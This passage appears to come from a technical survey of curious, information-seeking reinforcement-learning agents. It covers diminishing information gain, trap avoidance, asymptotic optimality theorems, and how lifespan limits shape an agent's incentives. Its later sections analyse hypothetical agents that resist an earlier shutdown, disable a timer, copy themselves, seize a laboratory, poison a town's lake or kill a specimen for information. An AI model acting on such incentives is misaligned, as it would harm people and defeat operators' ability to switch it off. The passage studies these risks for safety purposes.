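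Planning with fixed information gains wrongly assumes that the agent will learn the same amount on every visit to a place. In reality, each visit leaves less to learn. How much this error matters depends on how quickly the gains decline.

### Diminishing gains

The agent in this method represents what it knows about each action in each state by a set of counts, one for every possible next state. The prior supplies the starting counts, which need not be whole numbers, and each observation adds 1 to one of them. The predicted probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total, *n*. (Statisticians call such a belief a Dirichlet distribution. The uniform prior for the coin corresponds to a count of 1 for heads and 1 for tails.) For S possible outcomes, the bound that Sun and colleagues' proof gave for the coin becomes

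ḡ < (S − 1) / (2*n*)

where *n* is the total prior count plus the number of observations so far. Take a die of unknown bias with a starting count of 1 for each face. The first roll is worth 0.342 nats, against a limit of 0.417. After 94 rolls the limit is 0.025 nats, and after 994 it is 0.0025.

The limit holds for any sequence of observations, however unlikely. For three or more outcomes, Sun and colleagues also prove that the gain shrinks no faster than 1/*n*. But the agent must be right that the probabilities are fixed. In a changing environment, its counts would mix old evidence with new, and it could calculate that it had almost nothing left to learn about something that had since changed completely.

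Declining gains change the choice between staying and leaving. Suppose an agent has ten steps and two coins of unknown bias, three steps' walk apart. If it tosses the first coin ten times, it expects to gain 0.854 nats of information. If it tosses the first coin three times, walks to the second and tosses that four times, it expects 0.958. The second coin is worth the walk only because the agent hasn't tossed it yet. When gains were constant, an agent that meant to leave did best to go at once, but here it does well to collect the quick gains first.

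Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, compare this with an animal deciding when to leave a feeding ground. In foraging theory, the animal should move on once its current yield has fallen to the average yield elsewhere, after allowing for the time and energy the journey takes. They suggest that a similar rule might help a curious agent account for its declining gains, but leave the details to future work.

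How fast information gain declines matters in a different way for agents that also pursue a task. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies reward-seeking agents that receive a bonus for information about the effects of their actions. After N observations, the error in an agent's estimate of an action's value shrinks like 1/√N, but the information gain shrinks like 1/N. A hundred times as much evidence cuts the error by a factor of ten and the bonus by a factor of a hundred, so the bonus can fade while the agent is still badly mistaken. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that if the weight on the bonus doesn't grow with the number of episodes, such an agent can, with constant probability, permanently stop choosing the best action. Taking the square root of the information gain, with suitable scaling, fixes this.

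A pure information-seeker doesn't have this problem, because it has no reward to pursue instead of its experiments. If all its information gains shrink by the same factor, their order stays the same, so its behavior does too. It will pursue a thousandth of a nat as readily as a whole nat if every other option offers less.

### The corridor experiment

Sun and colleagues tested their shortcut in a world of 60 states, with two groups of five at either end of a corridor of 50. The agent had two actions. In the corridor these moved it with certainty, but inside the groups the researchers had generated the transition probabilities at random. The agent had to learn all of them, starting from a count of 1/60 for every possible next state. The researchers compared four strategies and show a typical run of 4,000 steps:

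| Strategy | How the agent chose its actions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Each action with equal probability | It had difficulty getting through the corridor |
| Q-learning | By scores learned from the gains of its past actions | It got stuck in its first group |
| Greedy | By the expected gain of the next step alone | It moved back and forth between the groups |
| Planning with frozen beliefs | By the shortcut described above | It moved back and forth and learned the most, especially early on |

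If the random agent's two actions move it one state left or right, then when it has just entered the corridor, it has a 1 in 51 chance of reaching the far group before it returns to the near one.

Q-learning gives every action in every state a score. After each step, the agent adjusts the score towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted score of the best action available next. Here the reward was the information gained, an approach introduced by Storck and colleagues. It had worked in their ten-state world, where only one state offered much to learn and the agent had no reason to leave it. In the corridor world, staying put was a disadvantage. A corridor move always has the same result, so the agent soon learns little from repeating it. With this prior, the first attempt at a given move yields 3.12 nats, the second 0.19, the third 0.07 and the fourth 0.04. Moves inside the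 group had uncertain results and continued to yield information. The score for entering the corridor therefore fell below the score for staying, and the agent never found out what was at the other end.

The greedy agent doesn't look ahead either, but it succeeded because it used the gain it expected from a move, while the Q-learner used the gains it had received. After one try, the agent still gives a 49% chance to a different result next time, which would bring 3.31 nats. A second try is therefore worth 1.72 nats in expectation, even though it will actually bring 0.19. The expected gain of a corridor move falls with each repetition, so in each corridor state the greedy agent picks the direction it has tried less often, which eventually carries it across. It also helped that there was much to learn in the corridor, which contained 100 of the 120 combinations of state and action. If the agent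 had known the corridor in advance, the walk would have taught it nothing, as in the example of the two rooms, and a greedy agent would have had no reason to set out while it could still learn anything from the first group.

A single typical run cannot show how reliable these differences are. Little and Sommer tested more broadly, using 200 randomly generated worlds of each of three kinds. They measured how far the agent's model was from the true probabilities, which is a better test of learning than the agent's own estimate of its gains. Their planner, like that of Sun and colleagues, treated its beliefs as frozen, and it looked ten steps ahead.

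Planning made the greatest difference in mazes of 36 rooms, where greedy agents did no better than random ones. In worlds of ten states with unstructured transitions, planning helped little because moving at random was nearly as good as being able to jump to any state at will. Q-learning from past gains generally did worse than moving at random. The planner lost surprisingly little by relying on its own incomplete model, since giving it the true probabilities helped only in the mazes, and only slightly. But all the agents started with priors that matched the way the researchers had generated the worlds, an advantage that an agent in an unfamiliar environment wouldn't have.

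Little and Sommer also interrupted the agents from time to time to test how well they could use what they had learned so far to reach a given state or collect randomly scattered rewards. The planner was always among the best at both, although it had explored only to improve its model. In these worlds, the knowledge it gathered was therefore useful for almost any purpose. An information-seeking agent has no such purposes itself, but someone who later gave it a task, or copied its model, would start with a good knowledge of its world.

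### The assumption that every state stays reachable

Sun and colleagues prove that their shortcut approaches exact planning with the same discount factor. Let *c* be the smallest total count for any action in any state. The error from freezing the beliefs is at most a constant divided by *c*². The curiosity values shrink only like 1/*c*, so the error becomes negligible relative to them as *c* grows. But *c* grows only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If the world consisted of two separate parts, the counts in one of them would never change and the argument would fail.

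They therefore assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent choosing its actions at random could get from any state to any other. Under this assumption, they show that an agent using the shortcut will, with probability 1, try every action in every state infinitely often. If the agent gave up on some of these actions, the gains from the others would shrink towards zero while the gains from the neglected ones stayed the same. Eventually a neglected action would become the most attractive option, and the agent would try it, since it can always get back to it.

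This result is reassuring about learning but less so about behavior, because "every action in every state" includes the actions that a designer would least like to see. They cause no trouble in the proof because the assumption makes every mistake reversible, which is why Cohen and colleagues object to such assumptions. A proof that an agent explores efficiently under this assumption is therefore no evidence that it would explore carefully where some mistakes are permanent.

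The agent's prior makes a similar assumption. Its starting count is above zero for every possible next state, so the agent is certain from the outset that every transition has some chance of happening. It can come to think that escape from a trap is very unlikely, but it cannot represent the trap as permanent, even before falling in. If it fell into a real trap in the 60-state world and tried the same action 99 times without moving, it would still give that action about a 1% chance of freeing it.

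The experiments had no permanent traps either. The agent could walk the corridor in both directions. Little and Sommer gave their mazes 30 transporters that sent the agent to one particular room. They call this room an absorbing state, but they also calculate average path lengths between all pairs of rooms, so the agent must have been able to leave it.

Proposition 1 holds without the assumption, because the recursion works just as well in a world with traps, provided that the agent's hypotheses include them. The agent can then see in advance that a state with nothing left to learn has a curiosity value of zero. How well this protects the agent depends on what it believes before it has tried the fatal action, which is the subject of separate theorems.

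## Actions that cannot be undone

Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Cohen and colleagues show that agents in another class will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Some of these agents explore by following the same information-seeking policy. The two results are compatible, and the reason lies in what keeps a curious agent out of a trap.

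### What keeps the agent out of a trap

A trap deters the agent only because there is little or nothing to learn inside it. How strongly it deters the agent depends on how likely the agent thinks the trap is and how much it could learn elsewhere.

Suppose the agent comes across a lever that it can pull now or never. It gives probability p to the hypothesis that the lever will destroy it, after which every observation will be blank, and 1 − p to the hypothesis that the lever does nothing. Write v for the information it expects to gain from everything else in its remaining steps. If it leaves the lever alone, it expects v. If it pulls, it finds out which hypothesis is true, but it goes on to collect v only if it survives. Ignoring the one step that pulling takes,

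value of pulling = H(p) + (1 − p)v

where H(p) is the entropy of the two possibilities. The agent does better to pull whenever v is less than H(p)/p.

| Probability that the lever is fatal | Agent pulls if v is below | The same, if a fatal result teaches it nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.60 nats | 0.995 nats |
| 10% | 3.25 nats | 0.948 nats |
| 50% | 1.39 nats | 0.693 nats |
| 90% | 0.361 nats | 0.256 nats |
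| 99% | 0.057 nats | 0.047 nats |

The two columns of thresholds differ because the usual mathematics counts learning that the lever was fatal as a gain in information. In that mathematics, a blank observation still changes the agent's beliefs. A real agent would have no beliefs left to change, so its designer might not count that gain.

Ten tosses of the coin of unknown bias are worth 0.854 nats. An agent with nothing better to look forward to than those tosses would therefore accept a 50% risk of destruction to learn what the lever does, but not a 90% risk. If learning from a fatal result doesn't count as a gain, the agent would refuse a 50% risk and accept a 10% risk. An agent with a whole library still to read would refuse in almost every case.

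The agent avoids a trap only if it already believes the trap exists. It cannot test a fatal action and then decide, so that belief must come from its prior or from evidence about similar things. If its hypotheses leave out the possibility of destruction, nothing deters it from pulling a fatal lever, and it may have a separate reason to pull, such as finding out which of several lamps the lever controls. Even a correct belief does not deter the agent if the harm comes after its effective horizon, as with a leak that slowly ruins its sensors.

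Ring and Orseau reach a similar view of an agent whose code the environment can overwrite. They argue informally that the threat of death makes a knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous" but otherwise leaves its behavior as designed.

### What asymptotic optimality demands

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero, even if the gap itself does not.

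Suppose an agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent must choose the better action with a probability that approaches 1 over time. A weakly optimal agent may keep returning to the worse action in bursts, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them approaches zero.

Both definitions compare the agent's performance with the best possible from its current situation. An agent in a trap where no action gives any reward therefore meets both, because nothing could do better from there. Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent's reward with the most it could have collected from the start, so a single fatal mistake can make regret grow without limit. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues show in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that one method of exploration makes the average regret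 per step approach zero, but only under the assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues show that asymptotically optimal agents are also bound to fall into traps, even though asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, under which no past mistake counts against the agent.

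### The theorem

The result applies to any event, and requires a definition of when the agent can still bring an event about. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if the agent returns infinitely many times to some recognizable kind of situation from which a fixed plan of *k* steps would bring the event about with probability at least ε. A kind of situation is recognizable if a program could tell from the history whether the agent is in it. ε may be tiny, but it must stay the same every time. If no such kind of situation, plan and ε exist, the event has become inaccessible.

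The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. Such a value would mean almost maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as those rewards don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon.

Theorem 1 states that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment without a heaven, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Theorem 2 gives a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning opportunities for it no longer take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

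If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point where it can no longer destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that observations no longer depend on actions, but either definition invites objections. For example, the agent might have arranged for a copy of itself to continue elsewhere. The theorem holds for whichever definition the reader prefers.

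"Incapacitated" is a more debatable word. Cohen and colleagues admit that it doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. They think it apt for an advanced agent in the real world, and point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as a means of self-destruction. But an agent can also meet the formal condition just because its world grows safer. Suppose the second attempt at some action carries a 1/4 chance of destruction, the third 1/9, the fourth 1/16 and so on. The agent survives all of these attempts with probability 1/2. Because no fixed positive ε lies below all these chances, the survivor counts as incapacitated under the theorem, although it can do everything it could do before. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes that an asymptotically optimal agent will "essentially" die, which is a stronger claim than the theorem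 establishes.

### Why the agent must try everything

Both theorems rest on a lemma that Cohen and colleagues call "Try Everything". If a recognizable situation keeps recurring, then for any plan a program could carry out and any length of time, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, infinitely often follow that plan from that situation for that length of time. The version for weakly optimal agents requires the situation to take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

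To illustrate the proof, suppose the agent has pressed a single button five times without any good result. Now imagine a second world that matches the true one until the sixth press and then gives the maximal reward forever. A program could simulate this second world just as well as the true one, so it is among the environments in which the agent must become optimal.

Suppose the agent never presses the button again. Then everything it observes is equally consistent with both worlds, and it acts the same way in both. In the second world, a single press at any time would bring it a value of 1. Its actual value there stays below 1, because it receives the same rewards as in the true world, which has no heaven. The gap between the two values never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in the second world. To keep its guarantee of asymptotic optimality, it has to press a sixth time.

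If nothing happens, the same argument applies to a world in which the seventh press opens heaven, and then to one in which the eighth does. The general proof replaces the button with a plan of *m* steps and shows by induction on *m* that the agent must complete the plan again and again.

From here the theorem needs only one more step. If destruction stays accessible, some plan has at least an ε chance of causing it each time the agent carries it out. The agent carries it out infinitely often, and its chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most

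(1 − ε)ⁿ

which tends to zero. With an ε of 0.001, the chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 1% after 5,000.

The assumption about heaven matters because an agent that already received nearly maximal reward could safely ignore the button. Cohen and colleagues consider whether designers could deliberately give the agent such rewards and let it recognize that they had done so. The agent could then stop exploring, but this would basically amount to freezing its policy.

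The argument holds however unlikely the second world is. The agent may give it a probability of one in a trillion, but to be asymptotically optimal it must do well in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Asymptotic optimality would have required him to try. He thought it unlikely that he could fly and never jumped, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

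One commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online post about the paper, objects that people don't behave like this. The commenter doesn't wander around looking for piles of cash on the sidewalk, because abstract knowledge of the world limits where rewards are likely to be. This suggests a way around the proof, which no longer works if the designer removes every environment with a hidden heaven from the agent's hypotheses and requires good performance only in those that remain. But the agent has no guarantee if the designer removes the wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues chose the wide class of environments because the real world isn't a small system whose state an agent can fully observe. If the result covered only such systems, readers could still hope that the danger will fade as the technology improves, as the researchers expect for self-driving car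 crashes.

### Agents that explore by information gain

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that achieve this kind of optimality in all computable environments, two of which explore by seeking information. They say this is one of the few known ways to learn about environments this general. A simpler rule, such as taking a random action with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, can miss features that appear less and less often.

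| Agent | How it explores | Which result applies |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true | Theorem 2 |
| BayesExp | It seeks information for one effective horizon whenever the expected gain exceeds a falling threshold | Theorem 2 |
| Inq | It seeks information at random times, with a probability that depends on the expected gain | Theorem 1 |

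Thompson sampling walks into traps because it sometimes acts on a hypothesis that it considers improbable. If that hypothesis makes a fatal action look like the best one, the agent takes it. *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, an online post about reinforcement learning, describes the method under its other name, posterior sampling, and reaches the same verdict. (Cohen and colleagues class it as weakly asymptotically optimal, whereas Catt calls it asymptotically optimal in mean, a related condition on its expected performance.)

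Aslanides and colleagues specify that the threshold in BayesExp tends to zero. The agent's beliefs become accurate enough to act on, but it loses reward during bursts of exploration, so it is only weakly optimal. Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) considers bursts of various lengths and starts one with a probability that tends to zero. Catt notes that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal. The likely reason is that a deterministic agent is certain to lose reward when it is about to explore, even if it rarely does so, while an agent that explores with a probability of one in a million expects to lose almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly optimal if it uses a constant discount factor or something similar.

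During a burst, BayesExp and Inq follow the information-seeking policy that, according to Orseau and colleagues, avoids traps. The policy doesn't save them, and the lever example suggests why. The agent leaves a dangerous lever alone while there is plenty to learn elsewhere. As it learns about everything else, the expected gain from other actions shrinks, but the expected gain from the lever does not, since the agent has learned nothing about it. The threshold also keeps falling. Eventually the lever is the most informative option left and its expected gain exceeds the threshold, so the agent pulls it.

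This also explains a remark by Cohen and colleagues that all three agents try everything even in a world that has a heaven. Their methods of exploration don't depend on how well they are already doing, so they keep exploring even when they are collecting the maximal reward and don't need a better world.

### When a reward-seeking agent stops exploring

Reward-seeking doesn't by itself lead to reckless exploration. AIXI is an idealized agent that maximizes its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by their probability. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version of AIXI to show how this can happen.

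The agent has two actions. The safe action always pays 1/2. The risky action pays 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from that step on, and it may be that it never pays. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "never" and divides the other half among the possible starting steps 0, 1, 2 and so on:

probability that the risky action starts to pay at step *i* = 1 / (2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2))

This gives 1/4 to step 0, 1/12 to step 1 and 1/24 to step 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

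If the agent always plays safe, its value is 0.5. Suppose it instead tries the risky action once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it receives 1 and can go on receiving 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one payment and then plays safe, which has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early in its life.

Now suppose that the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. The value of any plan that includes another try, measured at the time of that try, is at most

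(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

even if the agent assumes, very generously, that it will receive the full reward whenever "never" is false. Playing safe is worth 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. It will also never resume, because the safe action always pays the same and gives it no reason to change its mind. By the same arithmetic, a single failure at step 9 or later is enough.

If the risky action starts to give a reward of 1 at step 200, the agent will miss it and keep collecting 1/2 forever. An asymptotically optimal agent would keep trying the action and eventually discover the change. But if each try also carried a small fixed risk of destruction, the asymptotically optimal agent would eventually be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to give up when further exploration isn't worth the risk. Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration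 to a mentor.

Ring and Orseau describe a similar effect in an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. In their example, one of the agent's two actions makes the environment delete its program for one step, then restore it. Once the agent considers deletion likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it never learns if the action later becomes harmless or useful.

### Whether the theorem covers a pure information-seeker

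Neither of Cohen and colleagues' theorems strictly applies to an agent that seeks only information. Both assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible at collecting reward, which a pure information-seeker does not seek. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* describes the information-seeking agent as strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, but the agent's objective in that paper is information, not reward.

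The proof doesn't work if information simply replaces reward, because it requires an imaginary world in which pressing the button once more brings the maximal reward forever. An agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn, so no world can keep giving it large amounts of information forever.

In the world with the safe and the risky action, the safe action gives the same reward under every hypothesis, so the agent learns nothing from it. The agent can always learn something from the risky action until it succeeds. After a failure at step 100, a try at step 101 has a 1 in 10,609 chance of succeeding, and the agent expects to gain a little less than 0.001 nats from it. The reward-seeker stops trying at this point because it would lose half a unit of reward with each further try. The information-seeker has no reward to lose, so it takes the risky action at every step,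 however many times it has failed. That it lacks the reward-seeker's reason to stop is an inference from the two objectives, and neither paper states it as a theorem.

The agent still has information to lose if it is destroyed, and this holds it back while there is plenty to learn. But Orseau and colleagues also prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. If the lever stays within reach and only pulling it could reveal what it does, it seems that an agent with an unlimited lifespan must eventually pull it. This is again an inference, and it fails if the agent can find out in another way. A wiring diagram, or the remains of an earlier machine that pulled the same lever, would let it learn the answer without taking the risk, so a curious agent may be safest where it has good indirect evidence about the dangers.

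Neither the theorems of Cohen and colleagues nor the lemma gives the probability that an agent will have been destroyed by a particular step T. The theorems describe what happens in the limit, and the lemma allows ever longer gaps between attempts. If an agent tried a plan at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its thousandth attempt would come after more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. With an ε of 0.001, it would have a 37% chance of surviving all thousand attempts. Another agent might try the same plan a thousand times in its first hour. Both could satisfy the lemma, but only the second would worry someone planning to run it for a year. For an agent with a fixed lifespan, the timing of the attempt is crucial, and the agent loses least if it is destroyed near the end.

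### Permanent for people but not for the agent

Nearly every action is irreversible in some sense. For example, an agent that opens a letter cannot return to a state in which the letter was never opened. If an information-seeking agent avoided every set of states it couldn't leave, it could hardly do anything, so its caution must depend on how much it could still learn afterwards.

Suppose an agent is studying a lake that supplies a town with water. If it keeps taking measurements, it expects to learn 3 nats in its remaining steps. It could instead release a compound that would permanently kill everything in the lake. It expects to learn 2 nats from watching the collapse and another 1.5 from studying the dead lake, so it prefers the release by half a nat. If it expected to learn only 0.5 nats from the dead lake, it would keep measuring and the town would keep its water, but only because the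 agent expected to learn more by leaving the lake alive.

Whether a loss is permanent for people and whether it is a trap for the agent are separate matters, and all four combinations are possible:

| | The agent can go on learning | The agent can learn nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| People can recover | A brief power cut | The operators switch the agent off for good |
| People cannot recover | The poisoned lake | An explosion that destroys the town and the agent |

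Trap avoidance gives the agent a reason to avoid only the two outcomes on the right. It would protect the town from the explosion, because that would destroy the agent too, but not from the poisoning of the lake.

The theorems of Cohen and colleagues apply to harm to people, because they hold for any event. For example, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in a world without a heaven and the event is "the agent poisons the lake", then with probability 1 the agent either poisons the lake or permanently loses the opportunity. The agent might destroy itself before poisoning the lake, but the theorem doesn't determine which happens first. After poisoning the lake, the agent could go on to the next thing it hasn't tried, which it couldn't do after destroying itself.

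## What a fixed lifespan changes

A fixed lifespan could make an information-seeking agent safer by leaving it less time for elaborate plans. But it also gives the agent a last step, when it has nothing more to learn and so loses nothing by destroying whatever it has been studying. How these two effects balance depends on exactly what ends.

Proposition 1 assumes that the agent's life and its objective both end at step T, but the two limits can come apart.

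### Four kinds of limit

The limit on an agent's lifespan may be part of its objective. Suppose an agent learns 0.1 nats per step, its objective stops counting at step 100, and a timer switches off its computer at the same step. Disabling the timer would take five steps in which the agent learned nothing. It would lose 0.5 nats and gain only information that its objective doesn't count, so it leaves the timer alone. But if operators switched the agent off after step 50, it would lose 5 nats, so it has a reason to resist them until step 100.

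If the objective counts gains up to step 200 but the timer still stops the computer at step 100, the agent can raise its total from 10 nats to 19.5 by disabling the timer. Richard B. Gibson, a bioethicist, asks whether designers should make an artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) mortal by giving it an internal shut-off point. An information-seeking agent would have a reason to remove the shut-off point unless its objective ended there too.

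The end may also come at random. Sun and colleagues, for example, interpret the discount factor γ as a chance of removal at each step. If that chance is always 5%, the agent has an average of 20 steps left however long it has already run, and it never approaches a known end. If it gains 0.1 nats per step, its future is worth 0.1/0.05 = 2 nats. Moving to a safer place that halves the chance of removal would raise this to 4 nats, so the agent has a reason to protect itself. If the 5% is only a number in its objective, no action can change it, so the agent has no such reason. The two interpretations of γ therefore lead to the same plan only while the agent cannot affect its chance of removal.

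Finally, a designer can divide the agent's life into short episodes and make its objective count only what it learns in the current one. The agent may keep its memory between episodes, but it gains nothing by preparing for the next episode or ensuring that it happens.

If the objective counts only changes in the agent's own beliefs, none of these agents gains from a successor whose findings it will never see. But even a short-lived agent can gain from a helper that reports back in time. For example, an agent that would gain 10 nats in 100 steps on its own gains 18 if it spends the first ten steps building a helper and then learns twice as fast for the remaining 90.

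Copies are harder to classify. Nothing in a history specifies which machine its actions and observations belong to. If a copy inherits the agent's memory and continues the same history, an objective written in terms of histories might count the copy's discoveries as the agent's own. An agent whose computer is about to stop would then have a reason to copy itself elsewhere. These incentives follow from the definitions of the objectives, but no theorem covers all of them:

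| What ends | Does it gain by running longer? | Does it gain by resisting an earlier shutdown? | Does it gain by leaving a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective, at step T | No | Yes, until T | Not from anything the copy learns after T |
| Only the process, at step T | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the objective counts the copy |
| The process, at random | Yes, if it can lower the chance of removal | Yes | Yes, if the objective counts the copy |
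| The objective, after each episode | No | Yes, until the episode ends | Not from anything the copy learns after the episode |

### Agents that can die

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies idealized agents that can rewrite their own code. It introduces the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent a very large payoff for turning itself into a simpleton that can only repeat a default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, a utility-maximizing agent accepts because the payoff is assumed to be larger than anything else it could obtain. An agent that wrongly believes it has received such an offer gives up its future for very little.

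An information-seeking agent would accept an offer only if it provided enough information, and the amount needed falls as the end of the agent's lifespan approaches. An agent that learns 0.1 nats per step would refuse an offer of 5 nats with 60 steps left, because it could learn 6 nats by itself. It would accept the same offer with 40 steps left, when it could learn only 4 nats by itself.

In their second paper, Ring and Orseau compared several agents with one whose only goal is to survive, meaning to keep its original code. They argue that under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent, because the box can supply the maximum reward at every step and the agent only has to remain able to use it. They argue that this isn't true of a knowledge-seeking agent, and illustrate the difference with a related agent that scores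 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. That agent tries to survive because it has to stay intelligent to be surprised, but surviving doesn't guarantee a surprise. Survival is only a means to discovery, and the agent would give it up for a large enough one.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no observations and takes no actions. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent with such probabilities acts as if death were a permanent state with zero reward.

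Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best, but it can when the value of death is fixed at zero. Rewards between 0 and 1 become rewards between −1 and 0, so death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if all rewards are non-negative (and some other action has a positive value), and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

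Expected information gain is never negative, so by this reasoning an information-seeking agent should avoid death. But this can depend on how the designer writes the utility formula. Ring and Orseau give their knowledge-seeking agent a utility of −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the prior probability of all its observations. Improbable histories score higher, as intended, but the score is never positive. If the agent's probabilities could sum to less than 1, as AIXI's do, death would be its best outcome, although Ring and Orseau describe an agent that tries to survive. Adding 1 to the utility would make death the worst outcome instead.

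A designer could use the same effect deliberately by subtracting a fixed penalty from the agent's reward at every step. If the agent learns 0.1 nats per step and the penalty is 0.15, it would rather be switched off. Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it was able to, before it could threaten anyone. They also acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem. An information-seeking agent with such a penalty would no longer avoid dangerous experiments, because the danger to itself would attract it.

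Martin and colleagues also show that survival makes an agent more confident of its safety. Suppose an agent initially thinks a machine is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 5% risk of death with each use. After surviving 50 uses, it thinks there is only a 7% chance that the machine is dangerous. This inference is correct given its evidence, but an agent in real danger never observes its own death, the one event that would prove the danger. They prove that AIXI's estimated probability of dying from the actions it takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk. AIXI may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

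If designers rely on random removal to keep an agent short-sighted, and the agent estimates its chance of removal from experience, its effective horizon grows as it survives longer. An agent that starts from a uniform prior and survives 98 steps puts the chance at 1% per step, even if the real figure is 5%. A discount factor written into the objective doesn't have this problem.

### A destructive experiment

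The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent studies the only living specimen of some animal and learns 0.1 nats per step. At any step it can instead dissect the specimen, which yields 1 nat and ends all learning. The best plan depends on the limit:

| Limit | Best plan | Value in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Known last step 100, no discount | Dissect at step 100 | 10.9, against 10 for never dissecting |
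| Unlimited life, γ = 0.95 | Never dissect | 2, against 1 for dissecting at once |
| Unlimited life, γ = 0.8 | Dissect at once | 1, against 0.5 for never dissecting |
| Episodes of 10 steps, no discount | Dissect at step 10 | 1.9, against 1 for the episode without dissection |

At each step, the agent can dissect now and gain 1 nat, or study once more and dissect at the next step for a total of 0.1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Waiting gains 0.1 nats from the extra study but loses 1 − γ because the discovery comes later, so waiting is better when γ is above 0.9. The comparison is the same at every step of an unlimited life, so the agent waits forever. With a known last step and no discount, the agent loses nothing by waiting until the last step, and it dissects then.

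When ordinary study yields less with each observation, an agent can switch from preserving a specimen to dissecting it within a single life. Suppose study yields 1/(2*n*) nats at the *n*th observation, roughly as with the coin, and γ is 0.99. Waiting one step reduces the discounted value of dissection by 0.01 nats, and study yields more than that only while *n* is below 50. The agent therefore dissects the specimen after about 50 observations, for a total value of about 2.65 nats, compared with 2.33 if it never did. An observer who saw it treat the specimen gently for 40 steps would be wrong to expect this to continue.

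Dividing the agent's life into episodes is worse for the specimen. An agent with a single life of 100 steps keeps the specimen alive until step 100, but if the designer divides those steps into ten episodes, the agent kills it at the end of the first. This prevents the agent from learning more from the specimen in the other nine episodes, but its objective at that point counts only the current episode. If the operators supply a new specimen for each episode, the agent will kill all ten.

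A horizon that moves forward with the agent has the opposite effect. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent maximizes what it will know a fixed number of steps from now. If that number is ten, the agent plans to study the specimen for nine steps and dissect it on the tenth, but it makes the same plan again at every step, so it never dissects the specimen. Many practical planners also look a fixed number of steps ahead and then plan again, so an agent may spare the specimen merely because of how it plans.

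A known end limits long schemes. Suppose the agent could spend 60 steps gaining control of a laboratory, learning nothing during that time, and then learn 0.2 nats per step. With 100 steps left, the scheme would yield 8 nats, less than the 10 from ordinary study. With 200 steps left, it would yield 28 instead of 20. But a known end also removes the agent's only reason to preserve the specimen, which was the prospect of learning more from it.

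The example also shows that an unpredictable lifespan can be safer than a fixed one of the same average length. If the agent faces a 1% chance of removal at each step, it lives for 100 steps on average. Future study is then always worth 10 nats, so the agent never dissects the specimen. If the operators instead draw the last step at random from 1 to 100 and keep it secret, the agent should wait until about step 91 to dissect it, when the chance that the current step is its last reaches 10%, and only about one agent in ten gets that far.

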